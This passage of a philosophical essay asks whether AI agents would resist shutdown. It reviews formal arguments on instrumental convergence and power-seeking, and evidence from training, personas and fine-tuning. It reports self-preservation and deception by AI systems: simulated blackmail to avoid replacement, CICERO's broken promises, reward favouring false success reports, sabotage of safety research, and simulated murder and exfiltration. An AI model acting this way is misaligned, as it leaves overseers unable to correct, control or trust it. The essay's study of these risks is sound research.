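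In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that covers a similar choice. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to press it. The theorem makes six assumptions about how the agent chooses, one of which is that it doesn't care for its own sake whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing. An agent with the opposite preference will try to press the button.

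In the archive example, not caring about interference is like setting c to zero. The agent would then resist even if staying on raised the chance of success only from 0.89 to 0.9. This makes Thornley's result striking, but its relevance to real agents depends heavily on whether they would be so indifferent.

Thorstad thinks many agents wouldn't be motivated to resist a shutdown request, and compares them to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting it has picked up, but would rather drop it than disobey its owner. An agent can learn from the request, because people who urgently ask it to stop probably have a reason. If the translator learns that it has been corrupting the letters, p might fall from 0.9 to 0.1, which is below q, so it would do better by shutting down. The request also makes carrying on less attractive to an agent that cares about doing what people ask.

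A defender of Thornley could answer that this assumes what is in doubt, that the agent cares what people want or trusts what they tell it. Thornley does argue that it would be hard to train agents always to do what we want, or to dislike interfering with shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that an agent can be imperfectly obedient and still be far from willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The dog doesn't always obey, but it won't eat its owner. This disagreement is about which goals agents will have, so Thornley's theorem can't settle it.

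### Counting outcomes

Perhaps we can predict self-preservation without knowing an agent's goals, because it helps achieve most goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, three that require the agent to keep running and one in which it shuts down. Since we know nothing about its goals, we assign each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is by the agent's standards, drawn independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so there is a 3/4 probability that the best outcome requires the agent to keep running.

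This figure depends on treating everything that could happen after shutdown as one outcome. But an agent can care about what happens after it stops running, just as people care about what happens to their children after they die. After a shutdown, the operators might leave the server idle, use it to run a newer model or donate it to a school. Counting these as three outcomes instead of one brings the total to six. Only three of the six require the agent to keep running, so the probability falls to 1/2, even though the agent can still do the same things while it is running.

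The probability that the best outcome requires survival isn't always the probability that the agent will choose to survive. It will be 1/2 in both cases if the agent can decide which of the three outcomes follows its shutdown. Suppose instead that it has no say and considers all three equally likely. It then has to compare the best of the outcomes it could reach by running with the *average* of the outcomes after shutdown. If the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it prefers to keep running with probability 5/6. (The best of three utilities falls below a value a with probability a<sup>3</sup>, and the average value of a<sup>3</sup> is 1/6 when a is the mean of the other three.)

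So we can get 1/2, 3/4 or 5/6 without assuming anything about what the agent wants. The result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes and how much control the agent would have over each group. Much of the formal debate about instrumental convergence concerns these two choices.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that certain things are useful to have and that they are rational to pursue. The first can be true when the second is false. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to make that much because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. To predict what an agent will do, we need the second claim.

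To test that claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Sia's desire function gives each possible world (each way that everything could turn out) a number for how well that world satisfies Sia. Gallow selects this function at random. Every world has the same expected number, and its actual number is as likely to be a given distance above the expected one as the same distance below. Each world's number is also independent of the others. The worlds are detailed enough to include Sia's own choices, so Sia might care about how it gets something as well as what it gets.

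If Sia's desires are random, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. This holds for any pair of acts in a one-off decision, including staying on and shutting down. But when there are three or more acts, some are more likely than others to be Sia's first choice, and Gallow finds three such biases.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected utility is an average, so its good and bad outcomes partly cancel out, while a certain outcome can be as good as the best world or as bad as the worst. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a fifty-fifty gamble and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. The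 effect may be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the chances of Sia choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias also doesn't clearly favour survival, because keeping a new and disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than switching it off.

Another bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. Sia would take the first of ten prizes only if it preferred that prize to all nine that follow. If the prizes' utilities come from the same distribution, the probability of that is one in ten.

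This bias towards acts that might lead to many choices can put survival at risk, even though a dead agent has no choices. Gallow gives the example of a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option, all else being equal.

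The last bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its current desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. If it keeps them, it gets whichever of two worlds it prefers, while changing them leads to just one world. If the utilities of these three worlds are drawn from the same distribution, the better of the first two beats the third with probability 2/3.

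Gallow concludes that we shouldn't consider Sia more likely than not to promote its own survival, and says the same about improving its intelligence, developing technology and acquiring resources. In an argument about people's power to override AI systems, *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses the biases towards keeping one's desires and towards having more choices later, but concedes that Gallow finds no bias towards self-preservation.

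Tarsney points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. The assumption that an agent's desires are random represents our ignorance of what it will want, and Gallow grants it to Bostrom only for the sake of argument. An agent that developers train for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. In that case, both Gallow's even odds and the 3/4 in the four-outcome example could be badly wrong.

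### Tarsney's defence

Tarsney probably offers the best defense of instrumental convergence. He defines power as the range of prospects an agent can choose from, where a prospect assigns a probability to each outcome. A dead agent has only one prospect, the one that results from doing nothing. A surviving agent could usually get the same prospect by doing nothing, and it also has others. So survival should never be worse than death for the agent, and will often be better.

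Like Gallow, Tarsney selects goals at random, but with weaker assumptions. He assumes only that we have no more reason to expect the agent to favour one outcome than another, that we can't rule out any utility function, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. He then considers four ways one position might give an agent more power than another.

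| What having more power means | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| All the other position's prospects, and at least one more | More likely than not |
| A range that extends beyond the other in every direction | Almost certain |
| A range that includes the other after we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| A range that extends beyond the other in every direction after we relabel the outcomes | More likely than not |

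The relabelling lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes. An agent that can have either coffee or tea has more power in this sense than one that can only have juice, even though the first agent can't have juice.

Tarsney argues that survival always gives an agent more power than death in the sense defined in the table's first row, and usually in the second row's sense too. If survival extends the agent's range in every direction, an expected-utility maximizer will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to stay alive.

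Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes, with what he calls "a modicum of idealization", that an agent that survives can do nothing and get the same prospect as if it had died. This seems reasonable if the agent wants paperclips and doesn't care how they are made. It fails if the agent wants to honour a shutdown request, because staying on would be disobedient even if it did nothing, or if it wants a newer model to have its server, because it would still be using the server. In Gallow's model, the agent, Sia, can value surviving and doing nothing differently from being shut down.

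But the defender can also point out that shutdown may be permanent, while an agent that stays on can usually shut down later. Staying on therefore keeps both options open, unless it matters that the agent stops now. Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power in itself. If such a dislike could be arbitrarily strong, we could never be certain that an agent would seek power. But if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is as likely to like power in itself as to dislike it, so on balance it might still be more likely to seek power than to avoid it.

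Tarsney also proves that, unless we know which kinds of agents are more common, we can't always predict which position a random agent is likely to choose from a complete ranking of positions by power. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. In position A, it can rule out any one outcome and make the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave each of the others at 1/6. An agent that considers three outcomes perfect and one terrible will choose A, which has an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 for B. An agent that considers only one outcome good will choose B, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

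An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it could gain almost absolute power, enough to bring about nearly any outcome it liked. Most expected-utility maximizers would be tempted to seek such power unless doing so required large sacrifices or they were already doing very well. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may have relatively little predictive value for agents in a world like ours, where anyone who seeks power faces many rivals and high risks.

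### The power-seeking theorems

Researchers had earlier tried to prove that most goals favour gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the most influential of these results in 2021. Thorstad explains it with an agent that can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, while the shutdown state leads only back to itself. Every state gives a reward, and the agent maximizes its total reward over time, giving less weight to later rewards.

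Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 3, the best states on the left give 2 and the best on the right give 1. The agent will shut down. If the same rewards are reassigned so that a suitable state in the right-hand room gives the 3, the agent will go there instead. Turner and colleagues proved that at least as many of these reassignments favour an act that offers more options as favour one that offers fewer. Because shutdown offers the fewest options, they took this to mean that agents would tend to avoid it.

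Thorstad objects that redesigning the environment can reverse this conclusion. His example replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can't leave once it enters. In each state, the agent might only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than either room, so the same theorem implies that most reassignments favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but then we could apparently make AI safe by giving it a Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, but then we can infer little about what the agent will prefer from the number of states.

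Few agents would plausibly care which sheep-counting state they were in, but this makes counting states a poor way to make predictions. The same problem caused the earlier fall from 3/4 to 1/2. Predictions should depend on how many outcomes the agent cares about and can control, which a diagram of its environment doesn't show.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by reassigning rewards. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get a person who would rather rob her. But it would be odd to say that the helpful person was lucky to avoid those values, or that adding blackmail and murder to the list of options makes that person more likely to commit a crime. The person's values came from upbringing and experience, not from a random draw among all possible arrangements.

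In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to add training to the model. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would make it perform perfectly in training. They then considered a new situation, where the agent could shut down or move to states it had never visited. Some of these are states the agent can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping its rewards for shutdown and for one of these recurring states produces a function that doesn't, as long as the agent cares enough about the future. Training hasn't affected either reward, so both functions are equally likely. The more recurring states there are, the less likely the agent is to accept shutdown.

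Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Language models also learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases. This is a good objection to assuming that training has no bearing on unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show what a model has learned about shutdown. Thorstad allows that current training may include few shutdown requests and that adding more would probably make systems safer. Experiments can test how well models generalize to shutdown requests.

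Much of Thorstad's criticism concerns a stronger conclusion than self-preservation, that AI agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the archive example, concerns like these would make c large. They might rule out robbery or a takeover but allow an agent to ignore a shutdown command when doing so seemed harmless. Evidence against catastrophic power-seeking is therefore weaker evidence against modest forms of self-preservation.

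### Compared with what?

Bostrom's argument also relies on the idea that an action can promote a goal, and Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that this idea is harder to define than it seems. An action presumably promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline would, but doing nothing doesn't always work as the baseline. Suppose Artie will get a job only if he does nothing, because any further contact would annoy the committee. Doing nothing is clearly the way to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

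Sharadin's solution is to say that taking one action *rather than* another promotes a goal. This makes some alarming claims less alarming. Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. He therefore has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this is worrying only if those are his only options.

Sharadin applies this mainly to resources. Almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts rather than none, but agents will rarely face that choice. Sharadin rejects the more worrying claim that almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts rather than moderate ones. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

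Bostrom's possible answer is that an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it really had made 32. Each check would make success very slightly more likely, so the agent might keep going if checking had no downside. But the benefit shrinks with every check, and even a small downside would soon outweigh it.

Sharadin says the argument also applies to other dangerous behaviour. It seems less effective against self-preservation, because an agent faces a choice between running and not running when someone tries to switch it off. But the agent often has more than two options. The translating agent could ask for another day or leave detailed notes for whoever takes over. Staying on might make a finished translation much more likely than stopping without warning would, but hardly more likely than leaving good notes would.

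### Keeping the same goals

If a software agent can survive as a copy, it may care more about preserving its goals than about preserving itself. Bostrom considers goal preservation in some ways more fundamental than survival, and Gallow finds it the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Goal preservation could also give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, if people wanted to switch it off to change its goals.

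Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips and then gives up that goal. Before the change, it can take every suitable means to making paperclips. Afterward, it no longer has the goal, so it never neglects the goal while holding it. We might criticize the agent for choosing its ends badly, but Bostrom's argument concerns only means.

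Southan and colleagues can accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They deny only that abandoning the goal is an instrumental mistake. Whether it is a mistake may matter less for predicting behaviour than how the agent makes decisions. Häggström's paperclip maximizer, for instance, will normally reject a change of goal because it expects fewer paperclips as a result. One reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, is that AIs will plausibly judge the future by their present values, because people do so and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't.

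An agent might instead care only about the current step of a task, or its training might have given it goals that shift easily with its instructions. Such an agent could let its goals change without regret or resistance. The timing problem also doesn't apply to survival in quite the same way. An agent that lets people switch it off may still want what it wanted before, so accepting shutdown could mean neglecting a goal it hasn't given up.

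### What a prediction requires

The agent booking a flight to Lisbon has little reason to resist shutdown, however intelligent it is, unless it also wants something else. If it is shut down before it pays for the ticket, the booking might be delayed, but the user can easily book the flight. Once it has paid, its goal is complete, and running for longer adds nothing.

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to make as much profit as possible, with no end date. There is always more profit to make, so the agent might always have some reason to keep operating. But if the owner wants to replace it with a better system, the agent should welcome the replacement if it cares about the shop's profit no matter who earns it, and not if it specifically wants to earn the profit itself. The owner's instruction doesn't determine which of these goals the agent has.

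To predict what an agent will do about shutdown, we need to know how far its goal extends into the future, whether others could achieve that goal, and whether the agent cares about anything that happens after it stops. We also need to know how much it cares about obeying people compared with finishing its task. The prediction also depends on whether the agent knows that a shutdown is coming, what it could do about it, and how likely it is to succeed. To predict whether it will deceive its overseers, we also need to know what they want, what they would do if they knew the truth, and how easily they could find out.

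Greater intelligence doesn't supply this information. It makes an agent better at working out whether resistance serves its goals, including when resistance would be pointless. Similarly, if an agent would gain more from its operators' trust than from a successful lie, it is more likely to realize this if it is more intelligent.

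## What evolution and training select for

Developers rarely write a language model's goals into it. They choose how to train it, and the training determines what it cares about, if anything, and how far ahead it plans. Animals got their motives from natural selection. Several writers argue that this difference explains why animals fear death and why machines need not.

### The evolutionary argument

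Animals that do nothing to avoid being eaten tend to leave few offspring, so after many generations most animals flee, hide or fight back. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others.

The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he blames the fear of a robot takeover on "a muzzy conception of intelligence" that owes more to Nietzsche's will to power than to science. Elsewhere he jokes that women are an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. A Human Progress essay quotes the joke with approval but adds that women also have a strong instinct for self-preservation. The example therefore helps show that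 intelligence doesn't require a drive to dominate, but not that it can exist without a wish to survive.

The essay also mentions some animals that don't preserve themselves. A honeybee can die when it stings, and a female praying mantis may eat the male after mating. Selection favours self-preservation only because staying alive usually helps an animal pass on its genes, so selection can also favour a fatal act that does this better. These cases support the evolutionary explanation because we can use it to predict when exceptions will occur, which we can't do from the animals' intelligence.

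In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) compares the two kinds of selection in more detail. Evolution acts on whole organisms, and one that dies before reproducing passes nothing on. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on training tasks, and researchers keep the designs and data that give good results. Neither process selects for the system's own survival. Even a version that performs badly is useful, because the next adjustment starts from it. Drexler concludes that AI systems by default have "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role.

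This is a good reason not to expect a survival instinct like an animal's, but an agent could still protect itself as a means to something else. Drexler replies that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that a system can reason about goals without having any of its own. That is a fair reading of the thesis, but it leaves open whether training will produce systems with final goals.

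In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people here because it can refer either to the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations, or to the narrow, temporary targets of computer programs. But some goals seem to fall between the two, such as an agent's goal of increasing a shop's profits over a year. The Human Progress essay recommends giving AI systems only conditional goals, such as doing a task while they are running and subject to further instructions. This seems sensible, but developers who train a model can't simply write in a condition and be sure the model will follow it.

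### Five clever species

People who expect machines to protect themselves often point out that every clever animal does. We can't tell from this whether intelligence or evolution is responsible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we start with three hypotheses: intelligence brings self-preservation, evolution brings it, or each species has it by chance, with a probability of one half. We then look at five clever species and find that all of them protect themselves.

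| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of the observation if true | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence brings it | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.332 |
| Evolution brings it | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.664 |
| Chance | 0.1 | 1/32 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

We divide each product by their total (about 0.903) to get the last column. The observation almost eliminates chance, but evolution is still exactly twice as probable as intelligence. Five thousand more clever species wouldn't change that ratio, because all of them evolved and both hypotheses predict the same thing about them. Someone who started out thinking intelligence was the more likely explanation would be equally justified in continuing to think so.

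Woodlice and worms avoid harm, so evolution can apparently produce self-protection without much intelligence. But an intelligent system that didn't evolve might still come to protect itself because of its intelligence.

To find out, we would need to observe an intelligence that didn't evolve. Suppose such a system has a 0.1 probability of protecting itself if the evolution hypothesis is true, and a probability of 1 if the intelligence hypothesis is true. If the system does protect itself, the probability of the intelligence hypothesis rises from 0.33 to 0.83. If it doesn't, the intelligence hypothesis is false, at least in the strict form used here. Language models are an imperfect test because, although they didn't evolve, they learned from the writing of people who did.

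### Motives that nobody selected for

Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, which people selected for traits such as docility. The comparison also suggests how a motive could survive without anyone selecting for it. Cattle inherited a fear of fire from their wild ancestors, although breeders didn't need them to have it. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but Drexler says that language models "echo the biological ancestry of their training data", and calls this the mimicry channel.

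Drexler accepts that self-preserving behaviour could also come from reinforcement learning (training that rewards a system for what it does), from designs that maintain goals over time, or from economic pressure, and regards all of these as risks that depend on people's choices. Training can produce a trait without selecting for it, as with the spandrels in Block's account of design properties.

AI systems could undergo something like natural selection, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between developers already causes this. The Human Progress essay replies that people still decide which systems to copy and favour cooperative, obedient ones. But it concedes that systems that copied themselves without human control would probably come to resist being switched off, and it suggests banning them. The evolutionary argument therefore depends on how people develop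 AI, and would not apply to every possible machine.

### How human text could pass on human motives

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the most developed account of the mimicry channel in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They use "persona" to mean a character that a language model can simulate.

The account starts with what a model has to learn during pretraining to predict text well. In one of its examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue this story well, a model has to keep track of what Linda and David each know and want. A model that can continue a story about a trapped miner needs some representation of the wish to stay alive and of what people do because of it.

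By the end of pretraining, the model can continue text in the style of many characters. To turn it into a chatbot, developers lay out each conversation as a script with lines for a user and an "Assistant", and have the model write the Assistant's lines. They then use post-training to make those lines more helpful and accurate. According to the persona selection model, post-training mostly refines a character that the language model could already simulate. Rewarding an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

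Character traits tend to occur together. Most knowledgeable, conscientious people in human writing also want to live, so if developers reward the Assistant for being knowledgeable and conscientious, it might acquire that wish without being rewarded for it.

The Assistant is an AI, so the model may also draw on the fictional AIs it has read about, including HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Marks and colleagues note that few fictional characters are comfortable with being turned off, and they want developers to add stories about characters who are to the training data.

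Training on human writing doesn't make self-preservation inevitable in a model, since that writing also describes martyrs, people who accept death calmly, and parents who die for their children. Post-training could favour any of these characters. Stories are often about people in danger, so a model may also learn a more dramatic wish to survive than most people ordinarily feel.

On this account, the wish belongs to the Assistant, and the language model underneath may not share it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares discussing the Assistant's psychology to discussing that of Hamlet, who isn't real. The comparison is limited because the Assistant's wants, unlike Hamlet's, can affect the world if the Assistant controls a computer.

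Marks and colleagues say that their idea isn't new and cite earlier work, including a 2023 paper in which Murray Shanahan and others described language models as role-players. Some people who hold this view emphasize the scenario a model is placed in more than the character it plays. In one simulation, a Claude model blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The Human Progress essay attributes this to a heavy-handed plot that kept pointing towards blackmail. It quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romance in a romance novel.

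If the scene matters most, a model should resist shutdown mainly in situations that resemble a thriller, but if resistance is part of the Assistant's character, the model should also resist during routine office work.

### Evidence for personas, and some doubts

Some of the best evidence for the persona selection model comes from training that had surprisingly wide effects. Models trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. Training on old-fashioned bird names made a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century and say that the United States had 38 states. In each case, the only apparent link between the trained behaviour and the new one is that the same kind of person would do both.

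According to Anthropic, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks likewise led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked for cheating during training. We would expect this if training changes the Assistant's apparent character, since someone who cheats when asked to needn't be malicious. Anthropic compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

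Fiction also seems to have an influence. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and supplied the start of a private thought about hiding its secret goal. The model completed the thought with "making paperclips", a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded this goal. But the prompt invited the model to invent a secret, so the result is better evidence of where its ideas come from than of what it wants.

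In 2026, Tice and colleagues tested the effect of such ideas more directly by adding descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pretraining data. The resulting assistant behaved worse. Adding descriptions of good behaviour had the opposite effect.

Researchers have also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that strongly affected whether narrow training led to broad misbehaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that the training strengthened something the model already had. However, Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, so such studies may overlook what post-training adds.

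A more general worry is that the persona selection model can explain too much after the fact. If models trained on insecure code had remained harmless, someone could have said that they had taken on the character of a careless programmer, since most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. A defender can answer that insecure code should make malice at least somewhat more likely, even if carelessness remains the more common cause. The bird names are also harder to explain away. Still, the theory would have stronger support if it correctly predicted surprising results.

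It is also unclear whether the Assistant accounts for everything a model does. One popular view is that the language model is an alien creature with its own goals, wearing the Assistant as a mask. A rival view is that it is more like an operating system that runs the character without wanting anything. Marks and colleagues describe a relevant experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the user proposed a coin toss to choose between an easy question about dice and a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. The researchers stopped the text during the user's turn, just before the result of the toss, and let the model continue it.

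The model chose the side that led to the dice question 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model usually treated the two sides as about equally likely across many versions of this test. Post-training had therefore changed more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle which picture is right. Which one is right matters a lot for predicting motives, because a goal that belonged to the underlying model might have little to do with human writing.

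### When reward favours deception

Reward can encourage deception even if nobody intends it and the system has no human examples to copy. Suppose a coding agent has failed to fix a bug. It earns 0.2 points if it admits this, 1 point if it falsely reports success and the reviewer believes it, and nothing if the reviewer catches the lie. If the reviewer catches a proportion d of false reports, lying earns 1 − d points on average. Training will therefore favour lying unless the reviewer catches at least 80% of false reports.

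With a penalty of 3 points each time the reviewer catches a lie, lying earns an average of (1 − d) − 3d, or 1 − 4d. Honesty then earns more if the reviewer catches more than 20% of false reports. This result depends on which reports earn points and how often the reviewer catches false ones, not on what the agent is made of or whether it has a general wish to deceive.

In 2022, Meta built CICERO to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. One part of the program planned moves that were likely to do well, and another wrote messages to the other players. Meta said it had trained CICERO to be largely honest.

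Park and colleagues' survey of AI deception describes a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone moved there, and told Germany that England trusted it. CICERO made the plan before the promise, so it hadn't simply changed plans.

Players win Diplomacy by gaining territory, which they can do by breaking promises. Meta's attempt to make CICERO's messages honest evidently didn't remove this advantage. But CICERO had also learned from records of human games, so we can't tell how much of its deceit came from pursuing success and how much from imitating people.

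A clearer example from the survey is the poker program Pluribus, which learned by playing against copies of itself and came to bluff because bluffing wins money. This shows that deception can arise without training on human text, although it doesn't suggest that Pluribus would deceive anyone outside poker.

### Changing self-preservation by changing the data

If training causes a model's self-preserving behaviour, changing the training data should change the behaviour. Several experiments have tested this with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller set of examples.

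de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to value its own continued operation. In one training example, the user asked "Are you alive?" The answer said that the model wasn't biologically alive but that shutting it down would lose unfinished work and what it had learned about its users. Another version of the data recommended keeping the system running for ordinary practical reasons, without suggesting that the model had a personal stake.

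The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 conversations about events such as shutdown and replacement. Another AI system played the other side for up to eight turns, and a judge model scored self-preserving behaviour from 1 to 10. The models whose training answers gave the most explicit personal reasons for continuing scored highest. In one conversation, a user of a university help desk repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that the university leave it running during an account migration. The judge gave this an 8, though the model did not refuse to obey or lie.

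In an experiment from the same paper, researchers pushed a larger model, Qwen3-32B, in the opposite direction by training it on 9,963 answers that Claude Opus had written from the perspective of a philosophy of impermanence. They measured how often the model chose murder or exfiltration (the unauthorized removal of data or of the model itself) in simulated scenarios designed to reveal self-interested misbehaviour. They also gave it difficult science questions.

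| Training | Science questions answered correctly | Murder | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 70% | 40–46% | 40–45% |
| Impermanence answers only | 48% | 5% | under 1% |
| Impermanence answers mixed with the model's own answers to unrelated questions | 69% | 5% | 3% |

The version in the last row had the same hardware and basic design as the original and did almost as well on the science questions, but its rate of simulated murder was only about an eighth as high. So a model's self-interested behaviour can change a lot while its ability, by this measure, stays roughly the same. However, the scenarios don't isolate self-preservation, and the training might have made the model less willing to harm people in general.

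The change was also fragile. After training a model on the impermanence answers, the researchers trained it further on unrelated material, and much of the original misbehaviour returned. In a single run, such a model lost up to 88% of the improvement. Another model, which had first been trained on documents about the philosophy, lost up to 39%. A disposition that ordinary training can largely undo seems quite different from an animal's fear of death.

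Training data can also affect what models say about shutdown, even when the data seem unrelated to it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would produce one of eight unexpected behaviours, including resisting shutdown. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each set and gave it 80 prompts, most of which announced that someone would shut down, pause or replace it. A judge model scored each response from 0 (no resistance) to 1 (clear resistance).

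The original model's average score was below 0.06. After training on the sets that one of the researchers' search methods found for this behaviour, the average was between 0.16 and 0.22. This is a clear increase, but the score is still low and measures only what the model said in a single reply. The researchers found 6,575 sets in total for the eight behaviours, and 72% of them also produced the intended behaviour in all five of the other models they tried.

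Ye and colleagues examined 64 of the sets and found that 67% increased shutdown resistance, though they had chosen only eight of the 64 for that purpose. They suggest that fine-tuning may simply have made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often answered with disclaimers or standard refusals. The result therefore need not mean that almost any training brings out a hidden wish to survive.

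It is also hard to predict how a model will behave by reading its training data. When machine learning researchers guessed which behaviour a dataset would produce, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An OpenAI model was right 86% of the time. So even when we have the training data, we may have to test the trained model to find out what the data favoured.

Some older evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training that rewards a model according to people's judgments of its answers. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, who found that models with more of this training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The models were answering questionnaires, and post-training has changed since 2023, but the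 result suggests that making a model more agreeable doesn't automatically make it more willing to be switched off. A persona that is eager to help might well say that it wants to keep helping.

### What a copied motive would show

If a language model did acquire a wish to survive from human text, the prediction that AI systems will protect themselves would be correct for that model. But the original argument inferred this from the fact that intelligent beings protect themselves, and a copied motive wouldn't support that inference.

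Many clever people write fluent English, and so do language models, but intelligence does not itself produce English. The models write it because they learned from people who do. We would expect an equally capable model trained only on Chinese text to write Chinese. Similarly, if models picked up a wish to survive from human writing, that would give us no reason to expect the wish in a system that learned from something else.

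Marks and colleagues point to programs that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without any human examples, so whatever goals these programs have didn't come from human personas. They also suggest that future AI systems might become less like human characters if developers train them for very unfamiliar work, such as interpreting genomic data or running hundreds of factories. Longer post-training might have a similar effect. These systems could still protect themselves if doing so served their goals or earned them rewards, but we could infer little about them from the human origin of a chatbot's motives.

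Copying also makes language models a poor test of whether intelligence leads to self-preservation. In the earlier calculation, observing that an unevolved intelligence protected itself raised the probability of the intelligence hypothesis from 0.33 to 0.83. That calculation assumed that such behaviour had a probability of only 0.1 under the evolution hypothesis. If human text can pass on evolved motives, that probability might be 0.8 for a language model. The same observation would then raise the probability of the intelligence hypothesis only from 0.33 to 0.38.

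A language model that accepted shutdown wouldn't settle the matter either, since post-training might have suppressed a tendency to resist. A better test would use a system that had learned without human writing and without any reward for staying on or shutting down, but whose model of the world included the fact that people could switch it off. The chess and Go programs learned without human writing, but their models don't include this fact.

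## Arguments that the material does matter for motivation

A system could come to protect itself because of its training or because survival helps it reach a goal, and neither route seems to require any particular material. Some philosophers and scientists object that minds depend on living tissue more closely than functionalists suppose, and one of their arguments implies that language models will be bad at defending themselves. Most of these arguments concern intelligence or consciousness, so it takes further work to see what they imply about motives.

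### Energy

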